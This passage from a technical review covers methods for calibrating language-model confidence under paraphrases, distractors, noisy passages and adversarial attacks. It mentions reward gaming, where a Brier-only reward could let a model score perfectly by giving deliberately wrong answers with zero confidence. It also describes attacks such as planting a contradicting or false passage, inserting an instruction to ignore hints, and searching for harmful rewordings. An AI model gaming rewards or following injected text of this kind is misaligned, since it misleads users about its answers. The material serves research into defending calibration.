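$$r = \frac{1-\mu}{\delta + 10^{-10}} \qquad\qquad c = \frac{p_0}{1 + e^{-\beta(r - \alpha)}}$$

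The software first rescales $r$ to run from 0 to 10, then chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to minimise the Brier score on 200 questions with known answers. The fraction multiplying $p_0$ is always below 1, so CaliDist can lower confidence but never raise it.

The first three rows of this table are Jawad and Caragea's examples, with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and no rescaling. The fourth row repeats the first except for the original confidence.

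| Response to the distractors | $p_0$ | $\mu$ | Average $p_j$ | $r$ | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches and stays confident | 90% | 0.95 | 95% | 1.0 | 24% |
| Keeps its answer and confidence | 90% | 0.05 | 90% | very large | 90% |
| Mostly keeps its answer, loses confidence | 90% | 0.10 | 40% | 1.8 | 41% |
| Switches and stays confident | 95% | 0.95 | 95% | very large | 95% |

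The fourth row shows a weakness in the formula. The model changes its answer every time, but its average confidence stays the same, so $\delta$ is zero and there is no penalty. Jawad and Caragea intended frequent switching to reduce the score even when confidence is steady.

The method still performed well in their tests. The table gives the average ECE over seven datasets for the two open models and over three datasets for the two commercial ones. The last column covers all three distractor styles.

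| Model and signal | Unadjusted | Agreement of 15 samples | CaliDist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, token probability | 0.152 | 0.187 | 0.041 to 0.045 |
| Qwen3 8B, token probability | 0.263 | 0.261 | 0.038 to 0.052 |
| GPT-4o mini, token probability | 0.206 | 0.199 | 0.028 to 0.041 |
| GPT-4o mini, stated confidence | 0.119 | 0.199 | 0.109 to 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, token probability | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.043 to 0.051 |
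| Gemini 2.0 Flash, stated confidence | 0.127 | 0.175 | 0.123 to 0.130 |

CaliDist barely helped when the commercial models stated their confidence in words. The flaw in the formula may be one reason, since models tend to repeat the same round numbers, which makes $\delta$ exactly zero. But the flaw can't be the whole explanation, because CaliDist roughly halved the average ECE of stated confidence in the two open models.

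Lowering confidence on every answer would also reduce these models' ECE, so AUROC is a better test of whether the distractors add information. On four datasets, CaliDist raised Qwen3's AUROC from 0.54–0.70 to 0.64–0.78, so the distractors helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

The comparisons with other methods are less reliable. Jawad and Caragea report that CaliDist often outperforms temperature scaling, which left Qwen3 with an average ECE of 0.241. But on a two-option task about paraphrased tweets, temperature scaling gave Qwen3 a Brier score of 0.39, while assigning 50% confidence to every answer would score 0.25. A high enough temperature would bring the score close to 0.25, so the baseline was probably poorly fitted.

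CaliDist also had a much lower ECE than SPUQ on common-sense questions (0.047 against 0.127 for Llama). However, SPUQ's published results on algebra problems are identical for Llama and Qwen3, which suggests a copying error.

### Confidence in rival answers

A model may rate a claim as likely simply because the prompt mentions it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) call this suggestibility in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. For example, a model that knows nothing about a person might be 60% confident that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% confident that he was born in 1990, even though at most one of these claims can be true.

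Their method, DINCO, divides the model's confidence in its answer by its total confidence in that answer and the competing answers. In the example, the confidence in 1980 becomes $60/(60+60) = 50\%$. If the model also gave 60% to 1985, the confidence in 1980 would fall to 33%.

The method first has the model generate plausible rival answers, and then asks about each in a separate prompt. If the model saw all the answers together, it could make the percentages add up to 100% by simple arithmetic, which would hide its suggestibility. The full formula is

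$$c_{\text{norm}} = \frac{f(a_0)}{\max\big(1,\; f(a_0) + \sum_i u_i\, v_i\, f(a_i)\big)}$$

Here $f$ is the model's confidence in an answer when asked about that answer alone, $a_0$ is the model's original answer, and the $a_i$ are the rival answers. A separate small model sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_i$. The weight $u_i$ is low if a rival repeats another rival, and $v_i$ is low if a rival does not contradict the original answer. The maximum prevents the formula from raising confidence when the total is below 100%.

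Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested the idea on Qwen3 8B with 1,000 trivia questions. The model's total confidence across ten candidate answers was higher, on average, for questions it got wrong. This fits their explanation that models are more suggestible when they know less.

DINCO's final score averages this normalised confidence and the agreement among sampled answers. With five rivals and five samples, it gave the results below. Each cell shows ECE, then AUROC. "Asked directly" refers to P(True).

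| Model and task | Asked directly | Agreement of ten samples | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, trivia | 0.387, 0.72 | 0.233, 0.78 | 0.177, 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B, trivia | 0.240, 0.82 | 0.236, 0.79 | 0.097, 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1, hard factual questions | 0.547, 0.64 | 0.220, 0.75 | 0.089, 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hard factual questions | 0.409, 0.62 | 0.170, 0.75 | 0.088, 0.76 |
| Qwen3 8B, claims in biographies | 0.433, 0.63 | 0.162, 0.77 | 0.076, 0.77 |

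On trivia questions, confidence based on agreement among 100 sampled answers from Qwen3 8B was still worse calibrated than DINCO's, even though it took 7.6 times as much computation.

Combining the two signals does not always give the best calibration. For Qwen3 1.7B, normalised confidence alone had an ECE of 0.084, less than half that of the combined score.

DINCO is also weaker without access to token probabilities. When it used only GPT-4.1's text output, its ECE was 0.161, but its AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.75 for sample agreement. Sample agreement would therefore have been better for deciding which answers to defer.

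### Pooling paraphrases in conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees how often a set of answers contains the right one, but rewording a question can change which answers are in the set. In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) try to make the sets more stable by pooling over six paraphrases.

For each paraphrase, a small neural network converts the language model's last hidden state into a probability for every option. An option's score is 1 minus that probability, as in the earlier conformal example. The software then pools each option's scores across the paraphrases using one of three rules. In the table, an option has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 under three paraphrases, so its scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6.

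| Rule | How it pools | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | averages the scores | 0.30 |
| Weighted | counts paraphrases closer in meaning more heavily | 0.21, with weights 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25 |
| Worst case | takes the highest score | 0.60 |

The software pools the scores of the calibration questions by the same rule, then sets the cutoff and builds the sets as in ordinary conformal prediction. The worst-case rule is more conservative and produced sets about 5% to 15% larger than those from the other two rules.

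The usual conformal guarantee applies if the calibration and test questions are all original, or all reworded in the same way. Pooling doesn't affect this, because conformal prediction works with any score as long as the data are exchangeable.

Most of the practical benefit came from the small network, not the paraphrases. With Qwen3 8B on five datasets, the sets averaged 2.89 options with the model's raw probabilities and 1.37 with a network trained only on original questions. Adding paraphrases to the training data and pooling over six of them reduced the average only to 1.33. However, with pooling, rewording a question changed 16% fewer of the options in the sets.

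Averaging raw probabilities over six paraphrases, without the network, made the sets less stable. It also lowered coverage, the share of sets that contain the right answer, to 86%.

### When only the test questions are reworded

In practice, a company might calibrate on its own questions and then receive questions that users have worded differently. The calibration and test questions are then no longer exchangeable. Xin and colleagues prove that the guarantee can still hold under a further condition, called distributional closedness:

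$$T(z \mid x') = T(z \mid x) \quad \text{for every paraphrase } z$$

$T(z \mid x)$ is the probability that the paraphrase generator turns question $x$ into $z$, and $x'$ is any rewording it could produce from $x$. The condition means that the generator must produce the same paraphrases, with the same probabilities, from "Who wrote Emma?" and "Emma is a novel by which author?" The pooled score depends only on those paraphrases, so it has the same distribution whichever version the user typed. The original wording therefore does not count towards the mean or worst-case score.

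Real generators are unlikely to meet this condition exactly. Xin and colleagues also prove a weaker result. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average difference between the two distributions of paraphrases, measured as the largest gap in the probability they give to any group of paraphrases. With $m$ paraphrases, coverage changes by at most $m\varepsilon$. A difference of 0.05 with six paraphrases allows a change of up to 30 percentage points, so the bound offers little assurance unless the match is very close.

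The paper's experiments used one procedure to reword the test questions and another to generate paraphrases for the score, and the paper does not show that this pair of procedures meets the condition. The table gives two coverage measurements for Qwen3 8B when only the test questions were reworded.

| Questions | Main experiment | Later check, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exam knowledge | 92.1% | 85.5% |
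| Reading comprehension | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Common sense | 93.2% | 89.5% |
| Dialogue | 95.9% | 87.6% |
| Summaries | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The main experiment suggests that the method is slightly too cautious, but in the later check, coverage was below the 90% target on four of five datasets. Both used mean pooling and the same target, so it is unclear why the later figures are lower.

An attacker can break the condition in two ways. They can write a rewording that the generator could not produce, which the condition does not cover. They can also choose the most harmful rewording, as the SECA search did, whereas the guarantee is an average over randomly chosen ones. If the generator's paraphrases keep the misleading phrasing, all six versions of the question can push the right answer out of the set. Xin and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover arbitrary rewording of test questions,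 and they do not address adversarial changes.

### Stable mistakes and hidden ambiguity

These methods can only detect doubt that changes the model's answer or score. A model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer to all ten paraphrases, which would make its confidence 100%. DINCO has the same problem if the model assigns 95% confidence to a wrong answer and almost none to the others, because the total is below 100% and the score stays at 95%.

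A false document in the prompt can have a similar effect. If the software rewords only the question, every version of the prompt contains the same false evidence, and the answers may agree because of it.

Paraphrasing can also hide ambiguity. "When did the team win the championship?" has no single answer unless the reader knows which team and championship it refers to. A language model that rewrites the question may use one interpretation in every paraphrase. The answers then agree, although the user may have meant something else.

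In *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to detect ambiguous questions put to Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a small model that answers questions about images. They made small changes that require no understanding of the question, such as replacing a word with a dictionary synonym, and measured how much the answers varied. When a language model paraphrased the questions freely instead, measured uncertainty on ambiguous questions fell, and the AUROC for telling ambiguous questions from clear ones dropped from 0.708 to 0.637. This AUROC does not measure how well the method separates right answers from wrong ones.

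Sampling answers to the unaltered question gave an AUROC of 0.644, so free paraphrasing detected ambiguity about as well as no rewording. This comparison covers one model and one dataset. A related test compared a language model with a simple program, both applying the same fixed rewriting rules. The AUROC was lower with the language model on all four datasets tested, by 0.013 to 0.040, though most of the differences were small.

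Simple word changes don't solve the problem either. In a test with Gemma 3 27B, they missed 164 of 540 ambiguous questions about images. In 154 of the missed questions, it was unclear which object the question referred to, and the model often chose the most obvious one however the question was worded.

### Extra model calls and informed attackers

All four methods need more computation than a single answer, and three of them need questions with known answers.

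| Method | Extra work per question | Questions with known answers | Tested against an attacker who knows the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPUQ | about five altered prompts, plus one call to write paraphrases | 30, to choose settings | no |
| CaliDist | one prompt per rejected option | 200 | not in the main experiments |
| DINCO | five rivals, each rated separately, plus samples | none | not in the main experiments |
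| Paraphrase-aware conformal prediction | six paraphrases, each run through the model | 7,000 in the main tests | no |

CaliDist takes little computation when a task has few options. With four options, it needs three extra prompts, compared with the 15 runs Jawad and Caragea used for sample agreement. DINCO takes 32% more computation than agreement among ten samples. Paraphrase-aware conformal prediction was 23 to 83 times slower than a single run, mostly because writing the paraphrases took so long.

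Such costs can cancel much of the saving from a cascade. If measuring confidence takes ten runs of the weak model, the cost per question in the earlier example rises from 5 to $10 + 0.2 \times 20 = 14$. Training a model to keep its confidence reliable avoids these repeated runs.

The lack of tests against informed attackers matters because defences often fail once an attacker takes them into account, as the router filter for improbable text did. An attacker could similarly search for a prompt that keeps a wrong answer stable across random paraphrases. Each attempt would take several model calls instead of one, which would slow the attack but not prevent it.

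CaliDist may be easier to defeat. An attacker who can edit the prompt could add an instruction to ignore all hints, so that the model keeps a wrong answer despite every distractor.

DINCO assumes that the model is about equally suggestible for all rival answers. A false passage that supports only one of them breaks this assumption. If it raises the model's confidence in a wrong answer to 95% and leaves four rivals at 5% each, the normalised confidence is still $0.95/1.15 = 83\%$.

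## Training models to keep calibrated confidence on altered inputs

Training could make a model's confidence reliable without running the model extra times for each question. Researchers have trained models for consistency, which means responding to an altered question as they do to the original, and for calibration, which means that their confidence matches their accuracy on both versions.

### How the two goals conflict

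Let $c$ be the model's confidence on a clean question and $c'$ its confidence on the altered version. Let $y$ and $y'$ be 1 if the corresponding answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A simple loss for each goal is

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = (c - c')^2 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{calibration}} = (c - y)^2 + (c' - y')^2$$

Developers can use the consistency loss on unlabelled questions because computing it doesn't require the correct answers. But a model that always states 100% confidence also has a consistency loss of zero.

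Suppose a model answers 85% of clean questions and 70% of altered ones correctly, and states one confidence for each kind of question. The table shows the two confidences that minimise $L_{\text{calibration}} + \lambda L_{\text{consistency}}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on consistency.

| $\lambda$ | Confidence, clean | Confidence, altered | Overconfidence, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 70% | 0 |
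| 1 | 80% | 75% | +5 points |
| very large | 77.5% | 77.5% | +7.5 points |

The conflict disappears if training makes the model give the same answer to both versions of the input, because accuracy is then the same on both. This is a realistic aim for paraphrases but not for a typo that destroys the key word, since training cannot restore information that the input no longer contains.

### Training for the same answer

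Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, trained models for consistency without using any right answers. Their software puts each question into 4 to 15 prompt templates and treats the majority answer $a^*$ as if it were correct. It skips questions on which no answer gets more than half the votes. It then puts the templates that favour $a^*$ most strongly into a group $T$ and the rest into a group $S$. In simplified form, the loss is

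$$L = \frac{\lambda}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} -\log p_v(a^*) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \text{KL}(q_t \,\|\, \bar q) \;+\; \frac{w}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \text{KL}(q_s \,\|\, \bar q)$$

Here $V$ is the number of templates, $p_v(a^*)$ is the probability of the majority answer under template $v$, $q_v$ is the full set of token probabilities under that template, and $\bar q$ is their average over $T$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\lambda$, $\beta$ and $w$ are weights. The first term makes the majority answer more probable under every template. The other two terms pull the probabilities under each template towards the average of the confident group.

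The main measure is agreement, the chance that two randomly chosen templates give the same answer. If seven of ten templates give one answer and three give another, agreement is 53%. Across 11 classification datasets, training raised the agreement of Qwen2.5 3B by 11.6 points on average and its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by 8.9 points. Training with only the majority-vote term raised them by 11.7 and 8.4 points, so aligning the full probabilities added little.

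Agreement can rise while performance falls. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0%, but F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. The original model's majority answers were least reliable on this dataset, so training probably reinforced its mistakes.

Hejabi and colleagues did not measure calibration, and their loss may worsen it. The first term keeps falling until the majority answer has a probability of 100%, whether or not that answer is right. If the majority answer is right on 60% of questions and training raises its probability to 95%, the model becomes 35 points overconfident. Training would also remove the disagreement between paraphrases that SPUQ and similar methods use to detect uncertainty.

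*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) used questions with known answers. The training prompt has the model restate the question, write its own paraphrase and check that it would choose the same option for both. Choi then tested each model on three wordings of every question and measured the standard deviation of its accuracy across them. The XParaCon score is $-\log_2$ of the average standard deviation, so a score of 2 means a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and a score of 3 means 12.5. The table converts the published scores back into points.

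| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Spread across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | general knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B | general knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B | mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | general knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

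Llama became more consistent at mathematics, but its accuracy fell by 5 points. Its gains in consistency are probably inflated because Choi kept only questions on which the original Llama 3.1 8B answered one or two of the three wordings correctly under all eight orders of the options. Almost any change to the model could disturb that pattern and make the model look more consistent. Choi did not use the other two models to select questions, and their spread changed much less.

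*RoParQ* says the selected questions show "inconsistent confidence", but the phrase refers to whether the answers were right, not to a confidence score. Choi also reports no measure of calibration.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can train calibration directly. The model writes many answers, and training makes those with a higher reward more likely. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident wrong guess scores no lower than admitting ignorance.

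Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer and subtracted a Brier penalty:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

A right answer with 100% confidence earns 1, and a wrong one with 100% confidence earns −1. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The model therefore does best by stating $q = p$ and choosing the answer with the highest $p$. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, stating 60% confidence gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20.

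Both parts of the reward matter, because with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) includes a Brier-only reward as a baseline for its entropy-based reward.

The penalty also has to be bounded. A logarithmic penalty also favours calibrated confidence, but it grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. A calibrated answer that is right half the time would have an expected reward of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn 0. The reward would therefore favour the wrong answer unless the model's best answer had more than about a 65% chance of being right.

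Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both, one or neither of the two needed to answer it. They tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and six other datasets.

| Training reward | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other datasets ECE | Other datasets AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
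| Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was almost the same with the Brier penalty (62.1%) as without it (63.0%). The gain in calibration came mainly from the reward. When the model trained only for correctness was also prompted to reason about its uncertainty, its HotpotQA ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combined reward. But in the original experiment, expected calibration error (ECE) was seven times as high on the other datasets as on HotpotQA, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that it often remains high on unfamiliar tasks.

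### Good average rewards and bad confidence on altered inputs

The HotpotQA result is encouraging for inputs with irrelevant paragraphs or missing evidence, because the training questions already included both. It does not show that confidence would stay calibrated under typos, false passages or attacks that were not in the training data.

Training maximises the average reward over the training questions. If a share $s$ of those questions are altered and the model's confidence on them is off by $g$, the error lowers the average reward by $s\,g^2$. If 1% of the questions contain typos and the model's confidence on them is 30 percentage points too high, the average reward falls by only 0.0009. If the training data contains no typos, the model's overconfidence on questions with typos doesn't lower the reward, however large it is.

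A model can also be calibrated on average without distinguishing clean inputs from altered ones. Suppose 90% of questions are clean, with 85% accuracy, and 10% are altered, with 55% accuracy. A model that states 82% confidence on every question matches its overall accuracy but is 27 points overconfident on the altered ones. Its reward would be higher if it stated 85% on clean questions and 55% on altered ones, but it would have to learn to tell them apart.

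An attacker would pick exactly the inputs on which a good average hides the largest errors.

### How NOVA trains on noisy passages

NOVA, whose noise experiments appeared earlier, supplies the missing training data by including noisy passages. Liu and colleagues start from three rules. In the table, $f(q, P)$ is the model's answer and confidence for question $q$ with passages $P$, and $f(q, \varnothing)$ is its answer and confidence without passages.

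| Rule | When it applies | Desired response |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict independence | passages contradict each other | $f(q, \varnothing)$ |
| Noise invariance | some passages are irrelevant | the response with those passages removed |
| Parametric fallback | no passage helps to answer the question | $f(q, \varnothing)$ |

All three are consistency rules because each requires the model to give the same response that it gives to a different prompt. Liu and colleagues use calibration when choosing which of the model's own outputs to train on.

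The researchers gave each model HotpotQA questions with three passages. Each set included either the correct passage and a contradiction, the correct passage and unhelpful text, or only unhelpful text. The model had to judge each passage, decide whether the passages conflicted, and apply the rules before giving an answer and its confidence. It produced 16 responses per question, which the researchers filtered in several steps. The table shows how many of Llama 3.1 8B's responses remained after each step.

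| Filter | Responses left |
|---|---|
| None | 96,000 |
| The software can read the answer, confidence and judgments | 78,200 |
| The passage judgments are correct | 35,255 |
| The reasoning mentions the rules | 28,790 |
| The response has the best Brier score for its question | 4,895 |
| The question also survived for the other three models | 2,801 |
| The three types of passage group are balanced | 1,945 |

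The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its own 1,945 responses, so the method needs no stronger model to write the reasoning.

Two of the filters have weaknesses. One checks whether a response applies the rules by searching for words such as "rules" or "Step 4", so a response can pass without applying the rules properly. The Brier filter chooses a response after the outcome is known, which is different from rewarding calibrated confidence on average. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 4 of 16 attempts. A response that states the accurate 25% confidence has a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.06 if it is wrong and 0.56 if it is right. A lucky right answer with 90% confidence scores 0.01, so the filter keeps that overconfident response.

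### What NOVA improved

Calibration improved in all four models despite these weaknesses. The table gives the average ECE before and after training. The first test used three passages and all four question sets, the second used five passages and two of those sets, and the third used real Wikipedia search results from Contriever.

| Model | Three passages | Five passages | Real search |
|---|---|---|---|
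| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.411 → 0.266 | 0.292 → 0.196 | 0.472 → 0.193 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.366 → 0.264 | 0.224 → 0.157 | 0.517 → 0.306 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.407 → 0.311 | 0.265 → 0.207 | 0.429 → 0.286 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.437 → 0.344 | 0.328 → 0.231 | 0.548 → 0.415 |

The paper highlights average improvements of 10.9% "in-domain" and 8.0% "out-of-domain". These are the gains in the first two columns, measured in percentage points of ECE. "Out-of-domain" here means five passages instead of three, which is a small change. The real search results are a better test of generalisation, and the gain on them was larger, at 19 points. However, most of the models were still poorly calibrated after training.

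Prompting alone achieved about half of the gain with three passages. Writing the rules into the original models' prompt lowered their average ECE from 0.405 to 0.350, compared with 0.296 for NOVA. Fine-tuning on the same answers and confidence scores without the reasoning left average ECE at 0.406. The passage judgments therefore seem to matter, although this training data also lacked the rest of the reasoning.

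Accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points in three models but fell by about 5 points in Llama. A drop that large could outweigh better calibration for users who mainly need correct answers.

### Should conflicting evidence send a model back to memory?

The conflict rule contributed to the gain. When Liu and colleagues replaced the original Llama's responses only for prompts that had two or more passages containing an answer, average ECE fell from 0.411 to 0.336, the largest improvement among the three groups of prompts.

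However, the rule discards useful evidence. In the *Simpsons* example, three passages named three different planets, including the right one. After training, Llama identified the conflict, disregarded all three passages and answered "Xenon Prime" with 10% confidence. The low confidence was appropriate, but picking one of the three planets at random would have had a one-in-three chance of being right.

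Whether the rule helps depends on how much the model already knows. In the health experiment by Han and colleagues, adding one true and one false document barely changed accuracy in one order but lowered it by 11 points in the other. Falling back to memory would have lost almost no accuracy in the first order and improved it in the second. It would lose much more on obscure or recent facts, where memory is poor and even conflicting documents narrow the possible answers.

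Liu and colleagues defend the rule as a cautious way to calibrate confidence, but accept that a contradicting passage may be right and the model's memory out of date. A less wasteful rule would keep the answers the passages propose and divide confidence among them by how reliable their sources are. It would also be harder to exploit, because under the current rule an attacker can make the model ignore all the good passages by planting one contradicting passage.

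The rule also does not protect the model when all the answer-bearing passages are false. NOVA's prompt instructs the model to follow a passage if only that passage proposes an answer, and to trust several passages that agree. In the training data, a lone passage with an answer is always right, because none of the three groups contains only false passages. The model could therefore learn to be very confident when the only answers it is given are false, which is the case that did the most damage in the earlier experiments.

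### Training on the worst alteration

NOVA's noise is fixed in advance. Adversarial training instead searches for the most harmful change to each training input and trains the model on the result:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in N(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $N(x)$ is the set of allowed changes to input $x$, and $L$ is the loss. If $L$ measures only whether answers are right, training may leave confidence vulnerable to attack or even make it worse.

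In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) compared image classifiers with and without ordinary adversarial training, using four attacks that change confidence but not the predicted label. The table gives ECE under the most harmful attack, in percentage points, calculated with equal numbers of images in each bin.

| Dataset | Training | No attack | Worst attack |
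|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | standard | 3.7 | 47.2 |
| ImageNet | adversarial | 9.0 | 13.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 3.1 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 20.7 | 25.6 |

On ImageNet, adversarial training protected confidence well but moderately reduced performance on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained model was worse calibrated on clean images than the standard model was under the most damaging attack. A small change in ECE under attack is therefore evidence of good calibration only if ECE was low to begin with.

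Obadinma and colleagues designed a form of adversarial training to defend against their calibration attacks. It trains the model only on images altered to raise or lower its confidence without changing the predicted label. Under the maximum miscalibration attack, they compared this method with ordinary adversarial training, three leading models from a public robustness ranking, temperature scaling and several other methods.

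The best defence overall was compression scaling, a simple correction that maps low confidence scores into a narrower, higher range. It assumes that an accurate model should usually be confident, so a low score probably comes from an attack. The researchers conclude that defences against calibration attacks still have significant limitations.

In the earlier example of a complete attack, the model has 25% confidence in every right answer and 100% in every wrong one. Compressing the confidence range from 25–100% to 75–100% raises confidence in the right answers to 75% and lowers ECE from 0.80 to 0.40, but the model is still more confident in every wrong answer than in any right one. If the model were less accurate, this correction would also make it overconfident on inputs that had not been attacked.

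### When bad calibration looks like robustness

A model can appear to resist attacks because its confidence is so badly calibrated that the attacker's search stops working. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) found this effect in language classifiers and showed that it can be deliberate or accidental.

Many attacks choose edits by checking which ones lower the probability of the current answer, or by computing a gradient, which shows how fast that probability changes. With two options, a lead $m$ in log score and a temperature $T$, the probability of the top option and its gradient are

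$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m/T}} \qquad\qquad \frac{dp}{dm} = \frac{p(1-p)}{T}$$

Suppose an edit reduces the lead from 4 to 3.

| Temperature | Probability before | Probability after | Gradient before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 95.3% | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | about $4 \times 10^{-17}$ |

At a temperature of 0.1, ordinary computer arithmetic may round the change in confidence to zero, so the search cannot distinguish useful edits from useless ones. But the model's answer still changes as soon as another answer scores higher, just as it does at a temperature of 1, so the lower temperature makes useful edits harder to find without making the model more robust.

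An attacker can restore the signal by rescaling the model's scores before searching. Raina and colleagues therefore recommend that robustness tests include temperature scaling to check whether a gain is genuine. They also found that changing the temperature during training can improve real robustness.

### Certified calibration

A model that stays well calibrated under every attack researchers have tried may still fail under a stronger one. Emde and colleagues therefore compute a limit on how badly calibrated an image classifier can become under any pixel changes within a radius $R$, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. On a small CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 1 allows every colour value to change by about 1.8% of its full range, or a few values to change by much more.

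The method starts with a smoothed classifier, which combines predictions on many copies of an image with random noise added. Earlier mathematical results provide two guarantees for it. The predicted label stays the same for every change within the radius, and confidence stays between a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$. Because the answers cannot change, the worst Brier score follows directly:

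$$\text{Brier}_{\max} = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{\text{right}} (1 - l_i)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_i^2\Big)$$

Suppose a model gives one right answer with 90% confidence and one wrong answer with 60% confidence. An attack can move the first confidence only between 80% and 95%, and the second only between 50% and 70%. The Brier score is 0.185 without an attack and at most $(0.2^2 + 0.7^2)/2 = 0.265$ under one.

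The worst ECE is harder to compute because a small change in confidence can move an answer into another bin. Emde and colleagues search for the worst combination of confidences and bins, but their method finds only an approximate maximum. The reported figure is therefore an estimate rather than a strict guarantee, and it is too low if the search misses a worse combination.

They also fine-tuned classifiers on attacks chosen to damage calibration. For CIFAR-10 models of similar certified accuracy, this lowered the approximate worst-case ECE from 49.3 to 41.3 points at a radius of 0.5, and from 56.4 to 47.1 at a radius of 1. On ImageNet, the improvement was only 1% to 2%.

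The remaining figures are high and cover only images whose label the method can certify. At a radius of 1, the CIFAR-10 models in this comparison had a certified accuracy of 35% to 38%. Smoothing also takes a lot of computation, since the main tests used 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

These limits apply to small changes in pixel values, so they do not carry over to language models, whose inputs are altered by typos, paraphrases or added passages. If the possible edits are few, an operator could run the model on each one and record the lowest and highest confidence. For a question that allows 500 single typos, this takes 500 runs and gives exact limits for those typos, as long as the answer never changes. But two typos already allow about 125,000 combinations, and nobody can list every false passage an attacker might write.
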